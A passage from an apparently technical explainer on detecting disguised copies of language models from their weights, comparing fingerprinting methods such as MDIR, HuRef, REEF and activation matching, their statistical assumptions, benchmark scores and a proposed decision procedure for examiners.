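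After a Procrustes rotation, the same autoencoder explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance in the other copy's activations, depending on the position in the model. These values were within 0.025 of its scores on the model it was trained on.

Overfitting can't account for this. McCann fitted each rotation on a single batch with up to 128 rows per dimension, and the best rotation between unrelated Gaussian tables of that shape would reach a cosine of only 0.075. But explained variance is an indirect measure, because the autoencoder reconstructs the rotated activations from themselves. A high score shows that they look like the first model's activations in general, but not how close each row comes to its own partner.

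The fitted rotations also looked random. Their distance from the identity matched √(2d), the value for a Haar-random matrix, to within 0.1 percent, and their eigenvalues followed the Haar distribution. A secret rotation drawn at random to disguise a model would have the same properties. An examiner who has only activations and finds a random-looking rotation that explains 95 percent of the variance therefore can't tell whether the suspect model is a disguised descendant or came from a separate training run on similar data.

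An exact copy can be recognized because the held-out error falls to the level of rounding. A fit that explains 99 percent of the variance still leaves an error a tenth as long as a typical vector, about a hundred times what rounding to bfloat16 would cause. Descendants that have trained a lot since they were copied are the ambiguous cases. It is unclear how far McCann's result extends, because Pythia-70m is tiny, all nine copies had the same architecture and training data, and McCann lists models above 10 billion weights as untested.

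McCann's alignment was worst before the first layer, which suggests that the embedding tables of independent models fit less well than their middle layers. But that comparison used activations on running text, where common tokens dominate. For a given source model, the controls can test whether the embedding tables do fit less well.

### Letting the layers decide

Two models can represent text similarly without having the same neurons. To test whether the neurons are the same, the examiner can estimate Q̂ from the embeddings alone and use it to rotate the suspect's layers back. They then match a layer's neurons between the two models twice, once by gate rows and once by up rows. If the two matchings are unrelated, they agree on about one neuron on average, regardless of the layer's size. If the suspect is a copy, they agree on nearly all of them.

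Another check is to multiply the cosine between a neuron's up row and the source's by the cosine between their down rows. The product is 1 for a copy, even if the disguiser rescaled the neuron by a negative constant, because that changes the sign of both cosines. For unrelated neurons, the product averages about zero.

This comparison doesn't come with an exact p-value, but the examiner can compute one if the disguiser rotated the stream and left the neurons in their original order. Random initialization puts the neurons of an MLP in no particular order, and ordinary optimizers treat them all alike. If two models are independent, the order of one model's neurons therefore contains no information about the other's. The examiner can compute a similarity score, reorder the source model's neurons at random many times, and see how often the score is at least as high. By a theorem in Zhu and colleagues'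 paper, the resulting p-value is valid for any choice of similarity score.

In particular, the score can include fitting a rotation. The examiner estimates Q̂ from the embeddings, rotates the suspect's up rows back, pairs them with the source's rows by cosine and measures whether the pairing follows the original order. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the embedding table, so Q̂ is the same for every ordering. Even a rotation that closely aligns independent models can't raise the false alarm rate, because it doesn't depend on the neuron order. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this use of their theorem, but it answers their objection to fitting rotations, as long as the examiner judges the result by the order of the neurons.

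The theorem makes no assumption about the suspect model, so the source's developer doesn't need to trust anything the suspect's developer says about training. But if the disguiser also shuffled the neurons, their original order is lost and the test has no power. The examiner then has to go back to checking whether the gate and up matchings agree.

### The p-value in MDIR

Zhang and Goldstein's MDIR instead tests whether the recovered rotation is close to a permutation. Its null hypothesis is that the polar factor is Haar-random for unrelated models.

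Let c be the sum of the d entries that a permutation picks out of the polar factor. For a permutation fixed in advance, c is then distributed like the trace of a random orthogonal matrix, which is close to a standard normal variable. Zhang and Goldstein show that the probability of a value above c falls off like exp(−c²/2), and faster than that once c exceeds d/2. MDIR chooses the best of d! permutations, so they multiply by d!, a standard correction for making many comparisons:

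ln p ≤ ln(d!) − c²/2.

For the Qwen2.5-0.5B model with the replaced tokenizer, d = 896 and c reached 325.9. Then ln(896!) = 5,199 and c²/2 = 53,105, so ln p is at most 5,199 − 53,105 = −47,906, which means p is at most about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁵. The paper gives 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ because of rounding in c. At the first checkpoint c was 94.5, so c²/2 was only 4,465. The bound was therefore above 1, and the result was not significant. At this width, c must exceed about 102 for the bound to fall below 1.

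At d = 4,096 the break-even point is 245, or 6 percent of the maximum, and a Haar-random matrix typically reaches about 226. A perfect copy hidden by a secret general rotation scores about the same as the random matrix. Because the embedding step doesn't measure how well the rotation fits, overfitting can't mislead it, but it also can't detect a rotated copy.

Detection then depends on MDIR's permutation test inside the attention layers. For a copy with unaltered heads, the polar factor there is the identity, and c is at its maximum. A disguiser can rotate each pair of query and key coordinates by its own angle, as rotary position encoding allows. With random angles, the best permutation would still reach about half the maximum, far above 6 percent. MDIR matches layers using value matrices, which are a weaker choice because a disguiser can freely mix the values within a head. An examiner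 who suspects a deliberate disguise should therefore repeat the layer matching with queries or keys.

### What the p-value assumes

Zhang and Goldstein's proof of the null hypothesis assumes independent Gaussian numbers, which trained embeddings are not. It is enough, though, that every rotation of the suspect's table would have been equally likely. This holds if neither the initialization nor the training favors any direction. AdamW and the learned gains treat the coordinates separately, so the null hypothesis is only approximately true for most real models.

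The approximation matters because the bound falls steeply as c grows. At d = 4,096, near the break-even point, each additional unit of c divides the bound by e²⁴⁵, or about 10¹⁰⁶. Suppose both models have some unusually large coordinates that training makes behave alike. The best permutation would pair them up, and about 20 such pairs would bring two unrelated models to the break-even point. One or two more would make the models look certain to be related. A p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ is therefore correct only if the null hypothesis is exactly right, and it is much smaller than the chance that someone mislabelled a file.

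The practical evidence here is stronger than the theory. On LeaFBench, Zhang and Goldstein got the same classifications with any p-value threshold between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵. For a model with d = 4,096, the lowest threshold corresponds to c = 0.19d, about three times the break-even value. An examiner should report c/d next to the p-value and compare c/d with its values for the controls.

The null hypothesis is that two models are unrelated, and both papers count models as related if they started from the same random weights, even if no trained weights ever passed between them. Zhang and Goldstein's results for 291-million-weight models, which covered two random seeds and two datasets, fit this definition. Only models with the same seed had aligned embeddings. Pairs with different seeds gave no significant p-value, even when they were trained on the same data. This supports the claim that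 the method detects shared weights and not shared data, although the experiment included only four models.

Two developers who use the same public code, default seed and model shape could start from identical weights by accident. An examiner who finds aligned coordinates but very different weights should therefore ask for the initialization settings before alleging copying. Conversely, these weight comparisons are not designed to detect distillation, in which a model is trained from fresh random weights to imitate another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent.

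In the same four-model experiment, the polar factors inside the attention layers had block patterns even between models with different seeds. Rotary position encoding is a plausible cause, because a given pair of coordinates rotates at the same speed in every model and may therefore serve a similar function. The patterns did not make the p-values significant, but they show that the Haar assumption is weaker inside the layers than for the embeddings.

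### Benchmark scores

LeaFBench tests whether a method can distinguish related pairs of public models from unrelated pairs. Zhang and Goldstein report these results. AUC is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair. The last column is the share of related pairs detected when 1 percent of unrelated pairs are wrongly flagged as related.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Found at 1% false alarms |
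|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprint | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.374 |
| REEF | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.634 |
| HuRef | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| PDF | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| MDIR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The benchmark is easy for methods that compare weights. It also contains no pruned models and apparently no model with a general rotation, since MDIR's embedding step would have missed one. Zhang and Goldstein added 25 models they chose themselves, including pruned and enlarged ones, and MDIR identified all the known relationships among them.

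On the 150 pairs that Zeng and colleagues assembled, their method AWM had an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.957 for HuRef and 0.778 for REEF. HuRef and REEF rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but the gap between them differs, so the scores depend a good deal on which pairs a benchmark includes. A perfect score on either benchmark is weak evidence that a method would catch a developer who is trying to hide a copy.

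### Methods that don't estimate the rotation

If a quantity doesn't change under rotation, the examiner can compare it directly and never needs Q. Several fingerprints work this way.

REEF compares two tables of activations, X and Y, using CKA, which depends only on the inner products between rows. If some rotation maps X closely onto Y, then XXᵀ is close to YYᵀ and CKA is close to 1. McCann's result therefore predicts that REEF will mistake independent models for copies. Zhang and colleagues report that it often does, and its scores on both benchmarks are consistent with this. With enough rows, CKA avoids the overfitting that comes from fitting a rotation, but independent models can still score highly because their activations really are similar.

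HuRef multiplies weight matrices together so that a rotation should cancel. One such product is EW_qᵀW_kEᵀ, where E is the embedding matrix and W_q and W_k are a layer's query and key matrices. Zhu and colleagues showed that someone disguising a model can prevent this cancellation by choosing new gains. They compared Llama-2-7B with models fine-tuned from it, with independent models, and with rotated copies of itself and the fine-tuned models, computing three such products for each pair.

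| Compared with Llama-2-7B | HuRef similarity, over three quantities |
|---|---|
| Vicuna and Nous-Hermes, fine-tuned from it | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Independent models | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Rotated copies of all three related models | 0.03 to 0.16 |

The failure comes from leaving the gains out of the calculation. The disguised query matrix is W_q' = R W_q diag(g) Q diag(1/g'), and the new gains g' stand between the two copies of Q that ought to cancel. After folding, let F_q = W_q diag(g) and F_q' = W_q' diag(g') = R F_q Q, and likewise for the keys. Then

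E'F_q'ᵀF_k'E'ᵀ = EQ QᵀF_qᵀRᵀ R F_kQ QᵀEᵀ = EF_qᵀF_kEᵀ.

So HuRef's attention quantity should work on these rotated models if the examiner folds the gains first, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Zhang and colleagues say that HuRef depends on a choice of input tokens, and that an accuser can pick tokens that make two unrelated models look similar. The examiner should therefore choose the tokens.

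Zhang and colleagues' method, SELF, uses no inputs. It takes the largest singular values of W_qᵀW_k and the largest eigenvalues of W_qW_kᵀ in each of the first few layers. They prove that neither reordering the stream's coordinates nor applying an invertible matrix inside the attention part changes these numbers. The same algebra covers any rotation of the stream, again only after folding the gains. Because SELF reduces each layer to a short list of numbers, two models with the same architecture and training recipe could have similar lists without sharing any weights, so here too the examiner needs controls. Zeng and colleagues make the same criticism of PDF, which compares how the standard deviations of the attention matrices vary from layer to layer.

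AWM applies CKA to query and key weights, which are more specific to a model than activations, but it misses general rotations.

Zhu and colleagues' activation-matching test is the strongest of these alternatives. It converts the agreement between the gate and up matchings into a number between 0 and 1. Rotations, new gains and shuffled neurons don't affect this number. It was too small for the software to represent on all three rotated models and on every related pair among 21 models of the Llama-7B architecture. On the 141 independent pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be, though Zhu and colleagues have no proof that the test gives valid p-values.

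They also tried to defeat the test by retraining. They replaced each of Vicuna's 32 MLPs in turn with a randomly initialized one of twice the width, and trained it to imitate the original on random inputs. When tested against Llama-2-7B, 31 of the retrained layers still gave values below 10⁻¹⁷³. The other, whose training had mostly failed, gave 10⁻²⁶. The test is therefore hard to evade, but a low value doesn't show that anyone copied the numbers in that layer, because training a layer to imitate another one closely can also produce a low value.

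A further experiment is less reassuring than its summary suggests. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and ran the test at four points.

| Training tokens | Activation-matching result |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.027 |

They read this as no false positives and little difference between checkpoints. Four numbers fall in a given order by chance 1 time in 24, and 0.027 isn't extraordinary. But the same pattern would appear early in training if two models trained on the same data slowly develop matching neurons. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the last checkpoint is at less than 1 percent of a full run. The independent Llama-7B models did complete their training and showed no such pattern, but their training data differed.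 An examiner who uses this test to accuse someone should have at least one fully trained control model that used similar data.

| Method | After a secret rotation with new gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | Still works | Independent models look related |
| HuRef | Fails unless the examiner folds the gains | Accuser can choose the tokens |
| SELF | Should work after folding | Short fingerprint, needs controls |
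| AWM | Fails | Misses deliberate disguises |
| MDIR, embedding step | No signal | Extreme p-values rest on the Haar assumption |
| Activation matching by Zhu and colleagues | Still works | No proof, little data on near-identical training runs |

Estimating Q̂ does not require running the models, as the activation test does. It also lets the examiner compare the models weight by weight to see what the developer changed after copying, which no fingerprint allows. The two approaches fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to use both.

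### A decision procedure

1. Fit Q̂ on most of the embedding rows and compute the held-out cosine on the rest, after subtracting the averages. If the embeddings are unusable, fit on activations and hold out whole passages.
2. Do the same with several controls.
3. Rotate the suspect's layers back with Q̂, match the neurons by gate rows, and check the matching on the up and down rows. If the neurons seem to be in their original order, compute the exact p-value.
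4. Run the activation-matching test on every layer, for the suspect and for the controls.

The examiner should write down the thresholds before seeing the suspect model's results. Choosing tokens, layers or cutoffs afterwards can produce a match, just as a rotation with too many parameters can.

| What the examiner finds | What they can say |
|---|---|
| Held-out error at rounding level, in the embeddings and in all layers | The two models are the same model in different coordinates. |
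| Larger errors, but most neurons match on gate, up and down rows | The models share trained weights, and at least one of them has changed since. |
| Embeddings fit no better than the controls, but the layers match | The models share their layers, and someone has replaced or retrained the embeddings. |
| Some layers or matrices match and others don't | The models share those parts. |
| Embeddings or activations fit well, as they do for the controls, but no neurons match | The models represent text similarly. This is not evidence of copying. |
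| Nothing fits better than the controls | The examiner found no common origin. This does not prove that the models are independent. |

Some models match only in part. StripedHyena-Nous-7B took some of its layers from Mistral-7B and has a different architecture elsewhere. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' first blocks, the query matrices gave a p-value of 10⁻¹⁹⁰, while the gate and up matrices gave 0.52 and 0.72. A single score for the whole model would not have shown this difference.

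If no neurons match after a poor embedding fit, the examiner should first consider whether Q̂ is inaccurate. Unrotating with a bad estimate makes the layers of a real copy look unrelated. The activation-matching test is more reliable in that case because it doesn't use Q̂. If it gives a strong match, the examiner can re-estimate Q̂ from the matched neurons and repeat the comparison.

A match also doesn't show who copied from whom. All these measures have the same value if the two models are swapped, and both models may descend from a third. Zhu et al. and Zhang and Goldstein both list the inability to determine direction as a limitation of their methods. An accuser could take a rival's released model, rotate it, train it a little and present it as their own earlier work. To establish who copied, the examiner needs evidence from outside the weights, such as dated checkpoints or a cryptographic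 hash of the weights that one developer published before the other model existed.
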